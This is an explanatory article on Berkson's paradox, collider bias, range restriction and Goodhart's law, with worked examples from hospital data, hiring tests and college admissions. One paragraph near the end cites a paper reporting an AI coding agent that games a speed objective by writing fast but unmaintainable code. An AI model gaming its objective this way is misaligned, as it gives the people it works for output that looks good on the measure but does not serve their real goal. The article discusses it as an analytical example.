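# Berkson's paradox, collider bias and how proxies diverge from goals under selection

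## How selecting cases creates a correlation: Berkson's hospital example and colliders

Berkson's paradox is a statistical effect in which two traits that are unrelated in a population become correlated in a sample, because both traits influenced which cases entered the sample. Joseph Berkson (1899–1982), a physicist, physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, described it for hospital patients in 1946. *Why entanglement?* (2022) points out that he was not the first to notice it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later developed a theory of causal graphs that explains the effect, known there as collider bias, in general terms. It also matters outside medicine, because people select things such as job applicants, investments and AI outputs by scores that only partly reflect what they want.

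Two quantities are correlated when they tend to rise and fall together, or when one tends to rise as the other falls. The usual measure runs from −1 to +1. For yes-or-no traits such as having a disease, a correlation of zero means that knowing about one trait doesn't help in guessing the other. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases where it takes a given value or range, such as people over sixty. Selection means keeping only the cases that meet some criterion. It is a form of conditioning, though people often don't think of it as a step in the analysis. For example, a researcher who works from hospital records has conditioned on being in hospital before doing any statistics.

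### The hospital example

*Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) considers a question of the kind doctors were trying to answer from hospital records, whether cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder) causes or aggravates diabetes. The natural method is to compare how common cholecystitis is among a hospital's diabetics and among its other patients. Berkson's comparison group was patients with refractive errors (eyes that need glasses), which no one would expect to be related to cholecystitis. He showed that cholecystitis and diabetes could appear associated in this comparison even if they were independent in the population, as long as each condition gave a person a separate chance of being hospitalized.

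A simpler example with only two diseases shows why. In a population of a million people, two independent diseases, A and B, each affect 10%. Each disease leads to admission with probability 0.5, and other causes, unrelated to both, lead to admission for 5% of everyone. Someone with only one disease stays out of hospital if neither the disease nor the other causes put them there, so their chance of admission is 1 − (0.5 × 0.95) = 0.525. For someone with both diseases, it is 1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.7625.

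| | People | Chance of admission | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 10,000 | 0.7625 | 7,625 |
| A only | 90,000 | 0.525 | 47,250 |
| B only | 90,000 | 0.525 | 47,250 |
| Neither | 810,000 | 0.05 | 40,500 |

In the population, 10% of people have B, whether or not they have A. Among the hospital patients, about 14% of those with A have B (7,625 out of 54,875), compared with about 54% of those without A (47,250 out of 87,750). The correlation between A and B is zero in the population but about −0.40 among the patients. A doctor who saw only hospital patients might conclude that A protects people from B.

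Selecting hospital patients makes A and B negatively correlated among them. A patient who doesn't have A must be in hospital for some other reason, and B is a very common one. A patient who has A may be there because of A alone, so B is only a little more common in that group than in the general population. Selection also makes both diseases much more common among the patients than in the population.

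*Why entanglement?* has an extreme version, a ward where every patient has at least one of two rare viruses. Any patient there who lacks the first virus must have the second.

Among the people in the example above who stayed at home, B affects about 5.3% of those with A and about 5.3% of those without it, so A and B are not associated. Peritz (1984), in *Berkson's bias revisited*, found that whenever the causes of admission act independently, the bias affects only the selected group.

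### The odds-ratio rule

The size of the distortion follows from a short formula. The odds of having B are the number of people with B divided by the number without it. The odds ratio is the odds of B among people with A, divided by the odds of B among people without A. An odds ratio of 1 means no association, and anything below 1 means a negative one. Now write p11 for the chance of selection of a person with both traits, p10 and p01 for people with just the first or just the second, and p00 for people with neither. Then:

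odds ratio in the sample = odds ratio in the population × (p11 × p00) / (p10 × p01)

Selection multiplies the count in each of the four groups by that group's p, so it multiplies the odds ratio by the corresponding ratio of the four p's. In the example, this factor is (0.7625 × 0.05) / (0.525 × 0.525), or about 0.14. The factor doesn't depend on how common the diseases are.

The sign of the induced association depends on how the two traits combine to affect selection. Suppose the chance of admission is 5% with neither disease and 20% with exactly one, so each disease alone multiplies the chance by four. If having both multiplies it by sixteen, to 80%, selection creates no association among the patients. Below 80% the association is negative, and above 80% it is positive. When the diseases cause admission independently, the association is always negative. In this example, people with both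 would have about a 33% chance of admission, because some of them would have been admitted for either disease alone. Selection also creates no association if one of the two traits doesn't affect it.

*The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) turns this into bounds that don't require exact numbers. If both traits raise the chance of selection, or both lower it, and they don't reinforce each other, the odds ratio in the sample can't exceed the true one. The paper applies this to a study of sudden infant death in which the sample odds ratio between a mother's antibiotic use in pregnancy and her child's death was 1.42. If antibiotic use and infant death each made a family more likely to enter the study, without reinforcing each other, the odds ratio in the population is at least 1.42. When one trait raises the chance of selection and the other lowers it, the sample odds ratio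 tends to be too high.

Jiang and Ding also point out that Berkson's own figures produced a positive association, which the usual retelling leaves out. His comparison group, patients with refractive errors, makes this possible. In an example with invented rates, gallbladder disease affects 10% of everyone and by itself brings 20% of its sufferers into hospital, while diabetes brings in 10% and refractive errors bring in 20%. A diabetic who also has gallbladder disease then has a 28% chance of admission, nearly three times that of other diabetics. For a person with refractive errors, gallbladder disease raises the chance from 20% to 36%, which is less than double. About 24% of the diabetic inpatients therefore have gallbladder disease, against about 17% of the eye patients, so gallbladder disease looks like a risk factor for diabetes. If the admission rates of diabetes and refractive errors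 were swapped, it would look protective.

The choice of comparison group can therefore determine the direction of the bias. According to *An analysis of Berkson's bias in case-control studies* (1986), comparing hospital cases with community controls gives an odds ratio that is too high, comparing them with all other inpatients gives one that is too low, and comparing them with patients who have one particular disease can give an error in either direction. *Beyond Berkson* (2025) proves that a third disease that also causes admission can change the correlation between the first two from negative to positive, but not if the third is independent of each of them and of having at least one of them. The 5% in the worked example met this independence condition.

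### Chains, forks and colliders

A causal graph shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Pearl recognized that even without numbers, the graph determines much about which variables can be correlated and how conditioning affects those correlations. Each junction on a path through the graph is one of three kinds.

In a chain, X → Z → Y, X influences Y through Z. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives an example from admissions at UC Berkeley, where an applicant's gender may influence which department they apply to, and the department influences their chance of getting in. Conditioning on Z (here, looking within one department) removes the correlation between X and Y that this path creates.

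In a fork, X ← Z → Y, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) gives smoking as an example, since it leads people both to carry matches and to develop lung cancer. Carrying matches and lung cancer are therefore correlated, although neither causes the other. The correlation disappears if we look only at smokers or only at non-smokers.

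A collider is a common effect of two other variables, as Z is in X → Z ← Y. The path through Z creates no correlation between X and Y, which can be entirely independent, but conditioning on Z does. Hospital admission is a collider because both diseases affect it. A proxy score, a measurement used in place of a goal, is also a collider because it depends on both the goal and the measurement error.

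The general rule is called d-separation (the d is for "directional"). A path between two variables is blocked if it contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable the analyst has conditioned on. It is also blocked if it contains a collider and the analyst has not conditioned on that collider or any of its descendants, the variables further down the arrows from it. If every path between two variables is blocked, the graph implies that they are independent. If some path is open, they will generally be correlated, but the graph alone doesn't determine the sign or the size, which depend on numbers like the four p's above. In the special case where the factor is exactly 1, the two variables are uncorrelated among the selected cases even though the path is open.

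Selecting on a descendant of a collider can also create a correlation. In an example from Hernán and colleagues, a gene variant and smoking both cause heart disease, and heart disease leads doctors to prescribe a diuretic. If a researcher studies only people on the diuretic, the gene variant and smoking will be correlated in that group, because people on the drug are more likely to have heart disease. This happens even though the researcher didn't select on heart disease itself.

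The same example shows what explaining away is. Among people with heart disease, those who lack the gene variant are more likely to smoke, since something had to cause the disease. Conversely, learning that a patient has one of the causes makes the other less likely. These inferences depend on already knowing that the patient has the disease, and they don't imply that smoking affects whether someone has the variant.

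Epidemiologists had come to use "selection bias" for many different problems. Hernán and colleagues proposed using "confounding" for the correlation produced by a common cause, and "selection bias" for the correlation produced by conditioning on a common effect. Under their definition, selection bias includes Berkson's hospital example, volunteer bias, badly chosen controls and the bias that arises when patients drop out of a study.

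The last of these can spoil even a randomised trial. Suppose a drug's side effects make some patients quit, and severe illness does too. Among those who remain, the treated patients will tend to be less ill than the untreated ones, and the drug will look better than it is. Randomisation doesn't prevent this, because the selection happens afterwards.

Not everyone distinguishes selection bias from confounding so firmly, as the Society for Epidemiologic Research (2017) notes, and Hernán and colleagues describe a case where the distinction makes no difference to the analysis. In their example, a study includes only firefighters. Enjoying exertion leads people to join the fire service and to keep active. Their parents' social position also affects whether they join and, through childhood diet, their risk of heart disease. Restricting the study to firefighters therefore creates a correlation between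 activity and heart disease, even if activity has no effect on the disease. Researchers can correct for this by comparing firefighters whose parents had similar social positions, as they would for a confounder.

Comparing like with like can mean conditioning on a collider, which adds bias. An alternative is to weight the cases. If only one in four people of a certain kind stayed in the study, each one who stayed is counted four times. This works only if the investigators recorded everything that influences both staying in and the outcome, and the data can't confirm that they did. Berkson was more pessimistic about hospital data. Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, quotes him to the effect that any correction would require data that already answered the original question.

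### How much it matters in practice

For decades, Berkson's argument rested on arithmetic alone, and no one had demonstrated a real case. Its most prominent early use was in the dispute over smoking, where much of the evidence came from comparing lung cancer patients with other patients in the same hospitals. Berkson and others criticized those studies, and Morabia and Abel (2002) describe how epidemiologists eventually adopted the critics' ideas as core concepts of their field.

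Kraus (1954) gave a simple and, on the whole, convincing reply in *The Use of Hospital Data in Studying the Association Between a Characteristic...*. Berkson's example involved two diseases that could each put a person in hospital, whereas smoking is a habit, and a smoker with lung cancer goes to hospital because of the cancer. Kraus imagined a population of a million in which 60% of people smoke and smoking has no connection to lung cancer. Suppose half of the 1,000 cancer patients are in hospital, along with 0.5% of everyone else. Then 300 of the 500 cancer patients and 2,997 of the 4,995 controls smoke, which is 60% in both groups, as in the population. Smoking makes no difference to selection, so the factor in the odds-ratio rule is 1.

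Kraus also considered what happens if smoking causes some of the diseases in the control group. In his example, 80% of lung cancer patients and about 60% of other people smoke, and smokers are more likely to have the control diseases. Nearly 81% of the controls were then smokers, about the same as among the lung cancer patients, so a real association disappeared. This kind of error can create a false association only if smoking protects people against some control disease, which Kraus thought hardly likely. Repeated findings of an association in hospital studies were therefore evidence that it was real.

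The weak point is the premise that smoking by itself doesn't affect admission, which Kraus called "most probably correct" but didn't measure. The 1986 analysis raises the possibility that doctors consider a patient's exposures and illnesses together when deciding whom to admit, and that these decisions distort hospital samples more than Berkson's arithmetic does. Still, to produce the smoking result, doctors would have had to favour smokers much more strongly among lung cancer patients than among patients with many other diseases.

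As late as 1974, a review quoted by Sackett said of the bias that "its practical importance has not been established". Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues (1978) then tested for it in *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias*, using household surveys, which reach people whether or not they have been in hospital. Sackett, a member of the team, gives two of the comparisons, which cover 2,784 people, 257 of whom had been in hospital in the previous six months.

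| | Odds ratio, everyone surveyed | Odds ratio, recent hospital patients |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory disease and disease of the bones and organs of movement | 1.06 | 4.06 |
| Allergic or metabolic disease and fatigue | 1.89 | 0.37 |

In the first comparison, two practically unrelated conditions look strongly linked among the patients. In the second, a positive association turns negative. The first association is positive because 29% of people with both conditions had been in hospital, against 7% to 10% of people with only one condition or neither. That 29% is far more than independent causes of admission would produce, and this kind of reinforcement makes the factor greater than 1. Berkson's assumption of independence was wrong here, but the hospital samples were still misleading, as he had warned.

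These numbers are imprecise because the first hospital figure depends on only five people who had both conditions, and the second on only one. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around 4.06 runs from about 1.3 to 12, and the one around 0.37 from about 0.05 to 2.8. The first comparison is decent evidence of a distortion, but the second is compatible with no distortion. Both were also picked from a larger set of analyses.

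Autopsies show the effect more reliably because they include only people who have died. Conn, Snyder and Atterbury (1979), in *The Berkson bias in action*, applied an earlier demonstration that post-mortem studies find two lethal diseases together less often than their separate frequencies predict to cirrhosis and bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart. In *Observations by a statistical watchdog*, a statistician recalls a well-known professor who claimed from autopsy data that arteriosclerosis and cancer were negatively correlated. The statistician and a physician colleague used a small numerical example to show that different death risks could produce this pattern even if the two diseases were unrelated among the living.

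The size of the bias depends on how strongly both variables affect selection. It is probably small for a habit like smoking, which has little direct effect on who enters hospital, but it can be large for two diseases that each put many people there. Epidemiologists may have underestimated it. The Society for Epidemiologic Research recounts that they long assumed collider bias was weak, until a paper proposed it as the cause of a reversed association that had puzzled specialists in newborn health for decades.

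This problem still affects research on respiratory viruses. *Considerations for viral co-infection studies in human populations* explains that researchers rarely if ever observe the odds ratio between two viruses in the whole population, because the people they test are often patients who came to a clinic with symptoms. If two viruses seldom occur together in these patients, one may be preventing infection with the other, or the pattern may arise only because either virus is enough to send a person to the doctor.

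## A proxy score as the common effect of the goal and the error

Most of what people select for comes in degrees, unlike having a disease. A college might admit applicants whose maths and verbal scores add up to at least some minimum, and an employer might hire whoever does best on a test. The total or the test score is a collider, and the effect on correlations depends on how much selection narrows the collider's range.

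### Selecting on a sum

Take two desirable qualities, A and B, that each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and call the correlation between them ρ. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is 2(1 + ρ) for the sum A + B and 2(1 − ρ) for the difference A − B. If A and B are jointly normal, the sum and the difference are independent, so selecting on the sum doesn't change the spread of the difference. Suppose selection multiplies the variance of the sum by k. The correlation between A and B among the selected cases is then:

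new correlation = [k(1 + ρ) − (1 − ρ)] / [k(1 + ρ) + (1 − ρ)]

Variation in the sum makes A and B rise and fall together, while variation in the difference makes one rise as the other falls. Selection on the sum reduces only the first kind of variation. The correlation becomes negative once k, the fraction of the sum's variance that remains after selection, drops below (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). If A and B start out independent, any cutoff on the sum makes the correlation negative. If ρ is 0.5, it turns negative when fewer than about 44% of cases pass.

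A simulation of 100,000 pairs with a correlation of 0.50 agrees with this. Among the pairs whose sum was at least 4, about one in a hundred, the correlation was −0.54, close to the −0.55 that the formula predicts. Among the pairs in which A and B were each at least 2, it was 0.13. The results differ because a very high A can make up for a low B when only the sum matters, but not when each quality has its own minimum. Two independent qualities stay independent under separate minimums, because meeting one minimum doesn't change the chance of meeting the other. For positively correlated, normally distributed qualities, separate minimums weaken the correlation but never reverse it.

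Industrial psychologists have studied this because employers and universities often add several test scores together. In *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007) simulated two tests with a correlation of 0.50 and kept the top half of candidates. (Paul Sackett, a psychologist, is not the Sackett who wrote about Berkson's bias in 1979.) Selecting on the first test alone reduced the correlation to 0.33, and selecting on the sum reduced it to 0.05. When the two tests were initially uncorrelated, selecting on the sum produced a correlation of −0.47. The effect is largest when both tests have equal weight. When the first test counted three times as much as the second, the correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.13, and when it counted ten times as much, the correlation fell to 0.25.

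Belgian medical and dental schools admitted about 30% of applicants based on a total score that included a science test and a test of cognitive ability. Among the 1,787 admitted students, the correlation between the two tests was only 0.13, surprisingly low for tests of this kind. Correcting for the selection raised the estimate to 0.46.

The correlation can also become negative in real test data. *Berkson Goes to College*, by the statistician Allen Downey, uses the SAT scores of about 1,400 young Americans, whose maths and verbal scores had a correlation of 0.73. Among those with a total of at least 1320, the correlation was −0.33. For normally distributed scores with the national mean and spread, the formula predicts only about −0.08, but a perfect match is unlikely because the group above 1320 is small and scores on each test are capped at 800. Downey also considers a less prestigious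 college whose students all have totals between 1220 and 1320, because stronger applicants go elsewhere. There the correlation was about −0.8, because when students have nearly the same total, a higher score on one test almost has to come with a lower score on the other.

### Putting the goal and the error in place of the two qualities

The same thing happens when one of the two quantities is an unwanted error. A proxy score M is the sum of the goal G and the error E, so high scorers tend to have a lot of both, and the goal falls short of the score. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this regressional Goodhart, the simplest of their four versions of Goodhart's law. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is roughly that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target.

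Their model is M = G + noise, with the noise drawn from a normal distribution. If the noise, E, is independent of the goal, this has the collider structure G → M ← E. Their "ignored additional cause" model also has a collider structure, with a further factor X that raises the score without being part of the goal, such as a candidate's confidence swaying an interviewer. Manheim and Garrabrant don't mention Berkson or colliders, although one of their models of an adversary also relies on selection to create a correlation. In that model, the adversary's metric is its own goal multiplied by the error in someone else's proxy. The metric and the adversary's goal are uncorrelated at first, because the error is negative as often as it is positive. Selecting on the proxy favours positive errors, which makes the metric and the adversary's goal positively correlated.

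Suppose an employer has 10,000 applicants and hires the 100 with the best test scores. The goal is how well each would do the job. The goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, and the test scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, which is higher than for most real tests. The goal then accounts for 64% (0.8 squared) of the variance in scores and the error for 36%. The table shows the results for this cutoff and several others, with averages in standard deviations of the goal above the mean of all applicants.

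| Kept, by proxy score | Goal–error correlation | Proxy–goal correlation | Average goal | Average goal if selecting on the goal itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 50% | −0.45 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Top 10% | −0.70 | 0.48 | 1.40 | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | −0.81 | 0.38 | 2.13 | 2.67 |
| Top one in a million | −0.93 | 0.24 | 3.96 | 4.95 |

The negative correlation between the goal and the error is an example of Berkson's paradox, with ability and luck on the test in place of the two diseases. Among cases with exactly the same score, the correlation would be −1, because the goal and the error have to add up to that score.

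Hiring on test scores creates two problems for the employer. First, the scores overstate the ability of the people hired. They scored an average of 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on the test, but only 1.71 of that is ability and the other 0.96 is error. In experiments that compare several treatments, this overestimate is called the winner's curse. Second, some of the best applicants weren't hired, so the average ability of those hired is 2.13 standard deviations of ability above the mean instead of 2.67. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates these two problems for experimenters, who may want to know how good their chosen treatment is or whether a different one would have been better. An employer who knows how reliable the test is can fix the first problem by multiplying each score (measured from the average) by 0.64, but this doesn't fix the second because the ranking stays the same.

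### Why the proxy–goal correlation falls without reversing

Selection doesn't change the expected goal at each score. Someone who scored 3 on the test has an expected ability of 0.64 × 3 = 1.92, in the test's units, whether or not the employer discards everyone below 2.3. Ability also varies as much as before among people who scored 3. The correlation between score and ability falls from 0.80 to 0.38 only because the scores now vary less, while the part of ability that the scores don't predict varies just as much.

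This effect is range restriction, and its formula takes only a few steps to derive. Measure the proxy and the goal each in their own standard deviations, and let r be the correlation between them. The goal is then r times the proxy plus a remainder, which is independent of the proxy and has variance 1 − r². Selecting on the proxy shrinks its standard deviation from 1 to some smaller value u and leaves the remainder alone. The goal's variance becomes r²u² + 1 − r², which gives:

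new correlation = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For the top 1% of a normal distribution, u is about 0.311, and an r of 0.8 becomes 0.38. Brown, Oswald and Converse (2017), in *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction*, trace the formula to Karl Pearson's work of 1903 and give the reverse version, which recovers the correlation among all applicants from the correlation among those hired. In their example, a test has a correlation of 0.30 with job performance among employees, whose scores are half as spread out as the applicants', and the correlation among applicants would be 0.53. An employer who looked only at current staff could therefore mistake a fairly good test for a nearly useless one.

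The formula works reasonably well on real scores. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses data on 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT, another American college admissions test. The correlation between the two scores was 0.66 overall and 0.43 among people with SAT scores above 1200, for whom the formula predicts 0.41.

In this model, the correlation between the proxy and the goal stays positive after selection on the proxy. Stricter selection brings it closer to zero, but the average goal keeps rising. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls this combination "benign". The goal and the error, however, do become strongly negatively correlated, because they both help determine the score used for selection. The proxy is that score, and cutting off the low end of one variable in a straight-line relationship doesn't change the direction of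 the line.

Selection can reverse the correlation between the proxy and the goal only if it depends on something that both of them affect, or that shares causes with them. If someone could select on the equally weighted sum of the two, a starting correlation of 0.8 would become −0.07 in the top 1% and −0.24 in the top 0.1%, according to the sum-selection formula. Employers can't select on this sum directly because, as Sackett and colleagues note, they don't yet know job performance when they hire. But employers and colleges usually have other information related to the goal, and using it can have a similar effect.

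The Belgian admissions data appear to contain an example. Among the admitted students, cognitive test scores had a slightly negative correlation with later grades (−0.07), but after correction for selection the correlation was 0.16. Admission depended on a total score, so students with weak cognitive scores had to make up for them elsewhere, often on the science test, which predicted grades better. Selection also weakened the total score's correlation with grades, from 0.49 after correction to 0.28 among the admitted students, but did not reverse it. The corrected figures are estimates that depend on the relationships being roughly linear, but the contrast between the cognitive test and the total is what we would expect from the two formulas.

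### Why the tails come apart

In a 2014 essay, *Why the tails come apart*, Gregory Lewis discussed why the tallest people aren't the best basketball players, even though height helps. Similarly, a fast serve helps in tennis, but the players with the fastest recorded serves weren't the best of their time. One explanation is that extremes have hidden disadvantages, for example that very tall players are less agile. Lewis thinks such disadvantages are common but aren't needed to explain the pattern. A scatter plot of two correlated quantities usually forms a rough ellipse, and the point furthest to the right on a tilted ellipse isn't the highest point.

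Lewis also offers a toy model in which wealth is the sum of two independent and equally important traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. For every 10 people who are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 are 3 above. The 10 will mostly be close to average in conscientiousness, but about 11 of the 500 should be at least 2 standard deviations above average in it, and those 11 will be richer than a typical member of the smaller group. The smaller group is still richer on average, but it has too few people to include many who are also exceptionally conscientious.

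In this model, intelligence is the proxy and wealth is the goal. Unlike in the hiring example, the arrow runs from the proxy to the goal, so the goal is the collider. Selecting the richest people makes the correlation between intelligence and conscientiousness negative, but selecting the most intelligent creates no correlation between them. Range restriction is the same whichever way the arrow runs, because its formula uses only the correlation between the proxy and the goal. So the people who score highest on the proxy may not be the highest on the goal, even without collider bias.

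The first commenter on the essay notes that if you slice off the top right corner of one of Lewis's scatter plots with a diagonal line, the points in that corner look negatively correlated, which is sometimes known as Berkson's paradox. The diagonal line sets a minimum on the sum of the two variables. The commenter adds that a box-shaped cut, which sets a separate minimum on each variable, seems to work too. That isn't true for normal distributions, where a positive correlation stays positive after such a cut.

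Lewis's geometrical explanation represents the two quantities as vectors and mistakenly equates the cosine of the angle between them with R-squared, the share of variance one explains in the other. The cosine is actually r, the correlation, so an angle of sixty degrees means an r of 0.5 and an R-squared of only 0.25. Lewis writes that with an R-squared of 0.5, someone 4 standard deviations above average on the predictor should be 2 above on the outcome. The right figure is about 2.8, a level reached by roughly one person in 430 rather than one in 40. The argument still holds, but extreme scores on the two quantities diverge less than the essay suggests.

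The chance that the top scorer is also the best depends on the size of the pool. Another commenter cites a proof from around 1960 that the extremes of two correlated quantities become independent as the sample grows. If the quantities are normally distributed, the chance that the same person comes first on both therefore shrinks towards zero, even if the correlation is strong, unless it is perfect. The person with the highest score can still be among the very best, though. The extremes also coincide in some situations. *Why the tails sometimes don't come apart*, a reply from May 2026, gives Arnold Schwarzenegger's career as an example. His success in bodybuilding paid for property investments, and each success made the next one easier. Whether the extremes coincide then depends on the causal graph behind the data.

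### What to do about it, and whether it is Goodhart's law

Under regressional Goodhart, the option with the highest proxy value still has the highest expected goal value. Scott Garrabrant, who introduced the four categories in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), therefore advises choosing it. A better proxy also helps. In the hiring example, raising the test's correlation with the goal from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise the average goal value among the top 1% from 2.13 to 2.40.

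Garrabrant suggests accurately estimating how good the chosen option is by using a second proxy whose error is independent of the first one's. If the 100 people hired took a second, equally reliable test, they would average 1.71 on it, down from 2.67 on the first, and 1.71 is their true average ability in the test's units. Machine-learning researchers do this when they set aside data for testing. The second proxy has to stay out of the selection, since otherwise its error would be selected too. Even then, it would not detect an error that both tests share.

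Garrabrant considers the regressional kind the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid, because it occurs whenever the proxy and the goal aren't identical. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* (2019) objects to a definition this broad. Goodhart originally said that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". If average basketball ability keeps rising with height, then height was an imperfect measure of ability before anyone selected on it and is no worse afterwards. On this view, regressional Goodhart is just the obvious point that people can't perfectly optimise what they can't perfectly measure. The post would reserve the term for failures beyond that unavoidable error, though it allows that the size of the error may surprise people. A reply to the post cites Garrabrant's paper with Manheim, which describes a Goodhart effect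 as a collapse in the statistical relationship between goal and proxy.

In the hiring example, selection halves the correlation between score and goal, but it doesn't change the expected goal at each score, which is what an employer needs to choose between applicants. So the objection seems right for normal goals and errors, because the useful relationship doesn't collapse. The correlation falls mostly because the range of scores is narrower. The category is still useful as a warning to expect the goal to fall short of the scores.

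Some recent work uses "regressional" more loosely. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a paper on AI systems that exploit their scoring, defines the regressional kind as a correlation that degrades under optimisation pressure. Its example is an AI coding agent that is told to make a program fast and writes fast but unmaintainable code. Range restriction can weaken the correlation between speed and quality, but under Garrabrant's model the fastest code would still be the best on average. For quality to fall as speed rises, the relationship between them has to change at high speeds, or the error has to behave differently from a normally distributed one.

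## When selecting harder stops raising the goal

If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, stricter selection on the proxy always raises the average value of the goal, though by less than the scores suggest. This can fail, mainly when extreme errors are too common or when the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes at extreme scores.

### Errors with heavy tails

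Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, kept the model M = G + E and the independence of G and E, but allowed other distributions. The effect of strong selection then depends on the tails, meaning how fast the chance of exceeding a value shrinks as that value grows. If the error's tail is lighter than an exponential's and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal rises without limit as the cutoff rises. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the expected goal eventually falls back to the population average, so an employer who hired only the very highest scorers would do no better than one who hired at random.

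A case with goal value g scores at least t if its error is at least t − g, so a higher goal reduces the error the case needs. How much this helps when t is large depends on the distribution of the error. With a standard normal error, raising the goal from 0 to 1 makes a case about 15,000 times as likely to pass a cutoff of 10, and the advantage grows as the cutoff rises. With an exponential error, the advantage is the same at every cutoff. With a heavy-tailed error, whose chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to 1/x³, the same increase makes a case only 1.37 times as likely to pass a cutoff of 10, and 1.03 times as likely to pass a cutoff of 100. At very high cutoffs, cases with ordinary goal values and heavy-tailed errors therefore all have nearly the same chance of getting in, so selection hardly favours the better ones.

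Thomas and Kwa explain the same thing by comparing which combinations of G and E are most probable. Suppose the two have identical distributions and add up to 10. If they are standard normal, an even split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as probable as a split of 10 and 0, because one very extreme value is much rarer than two moderately extreme ones. A high score therefore usually reflects a good deal of both. If the probability density is instead proportional to exp(−√|x|), the uneven split is 3.7 times as probable as the even one, and for a total of 100 it is 63 times as probable. Almost every very high score then comes almost entirely from either the goal or the error. If the error has the heavier tail, it is nearly always the error, and the goal is an ordinary draw from the population. If the goal has a sufficiently heavier tail, very high scores come mostly from the goal, and the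 proxy works very well.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the exact conditions for the bad outcome. The goal must have a finite mean. The error must be subexponential, meaning that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. This property is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. Finally, for some power p greater than 1, t^p × P(G > t) / P(E > t) must shrink to zero as t grows. This last condition limits the rare cases that pass because their goal value is itself close to t. Each of them adds about t to the total, so they would keep the average up unless their frequency relative to cases that pass on error alone fell faster than 1/t.

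An exponentially distributed error is the boundary case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 with an exponential error. The expected goal rises with the cutoff at first, then stays exactly constant as the cutoff increases further.

### What happens to the correlations

The hiring example from the previous section shows how different the two outcomes are. As before, ability is normally distributed and the test has a correlation of 0.8 with it. In the heavy-tailed version, the error has the same variance as before and is equally likely to be positive or negative, but the chance that its size exceeds x is 1/(1 + x/0.75)³. This could describe a test that is usually accurate but occasionally gives a very wrong score, for example because someone got hold of the answers. The figures for the heavy-tailed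 error are calculations from this model, not published results. Averages are in standard deviations of the goal.

| Kept, by proxy score | Average goal, normal error | Average goal, heavy-tailed error | Goal–error correlation, heavy-tailed error | Proxy–goal correlation, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Top 50% | 0.64 | 0.72 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Top 10% | 1.40 | 1.48 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
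| Top 1% | 2.13 | 1.46 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.69 | 0.54 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Top one in a million | 3.96 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Under mild selection, the heavy-tailed test is better because most of its errors are small. The average goal peaks at about 1.65 when the employer keeps roughly the top 3%, then falls sharply as selection gets stricter.

As the previous section showed, with normal variables the selected scores all lie just above the cutoff, so collider bias pushes the correlation between the goal and the error toward −1 even as the average goal keeps rising. With the heavy-tailed error, the correlation becomes negative at first but then returns to zero, and the gain in the goal disappears with it. The selected scores now span a huge range, and an extreme error alone is enough to explain any of them. This is the limiting case of explaining away, in which a high score is no longer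 evidence of ability. The strength of the negative correlation between goal and error therefore doesn't show whether selection is working.

The correlation between the proxy and the goal is no better as a warning. As selection gets harder, it approaches zero in both versions, although the average goal grows without limit with the normal error and returns to zero with the heavy-tailed one. Among the top 10%, the correlation is 0.48 with the normal error and about zero with the heavy-tailed one, yet average ability is slightly higher with the heavy-tailed error.

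With the heavy-tailed error, this correlation also becomes negative for a while, which can't happen with normal variables. Expected ability is about 1.8 at a score of 3 (in standard deviations of the goal) but only about 0.4 at a score of 10. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain that a case with a low goal value needs a larger error to reach the cutoff, and a heavy-tailed error that exceeds a larger minimum tends to exceed it by more. Among the cases that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher.

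The paper also offers a rule of thumb for how strictly one can safely select. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, selecting more strictly than the top 49% may be counterproductive, and safely taking the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. This is too pessimistic as a general rule because it comes from a model in which the goal has an upper limit, so little is left to gain once most selected cases are near it. In the table, the goal has no such limit, and selection keeps helping until about the top 3%, even though the correlation starts at only 0.8.

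### Is it a catastrophe?

Thomas and Kwa call the return to the population average "catastrophic Goodhart". One reader objected that the name suggests real harm, whereas the theorem shows only that heavy selection achieves nothing. An AI company might even find that reassuring. Thomas and Kwa replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing its ability at one task after training on another. They also pointed out that the starting point may be bad. If a safety method leaves an AI system no safer than before, that is a serious failure, particularly if the system is very capable.

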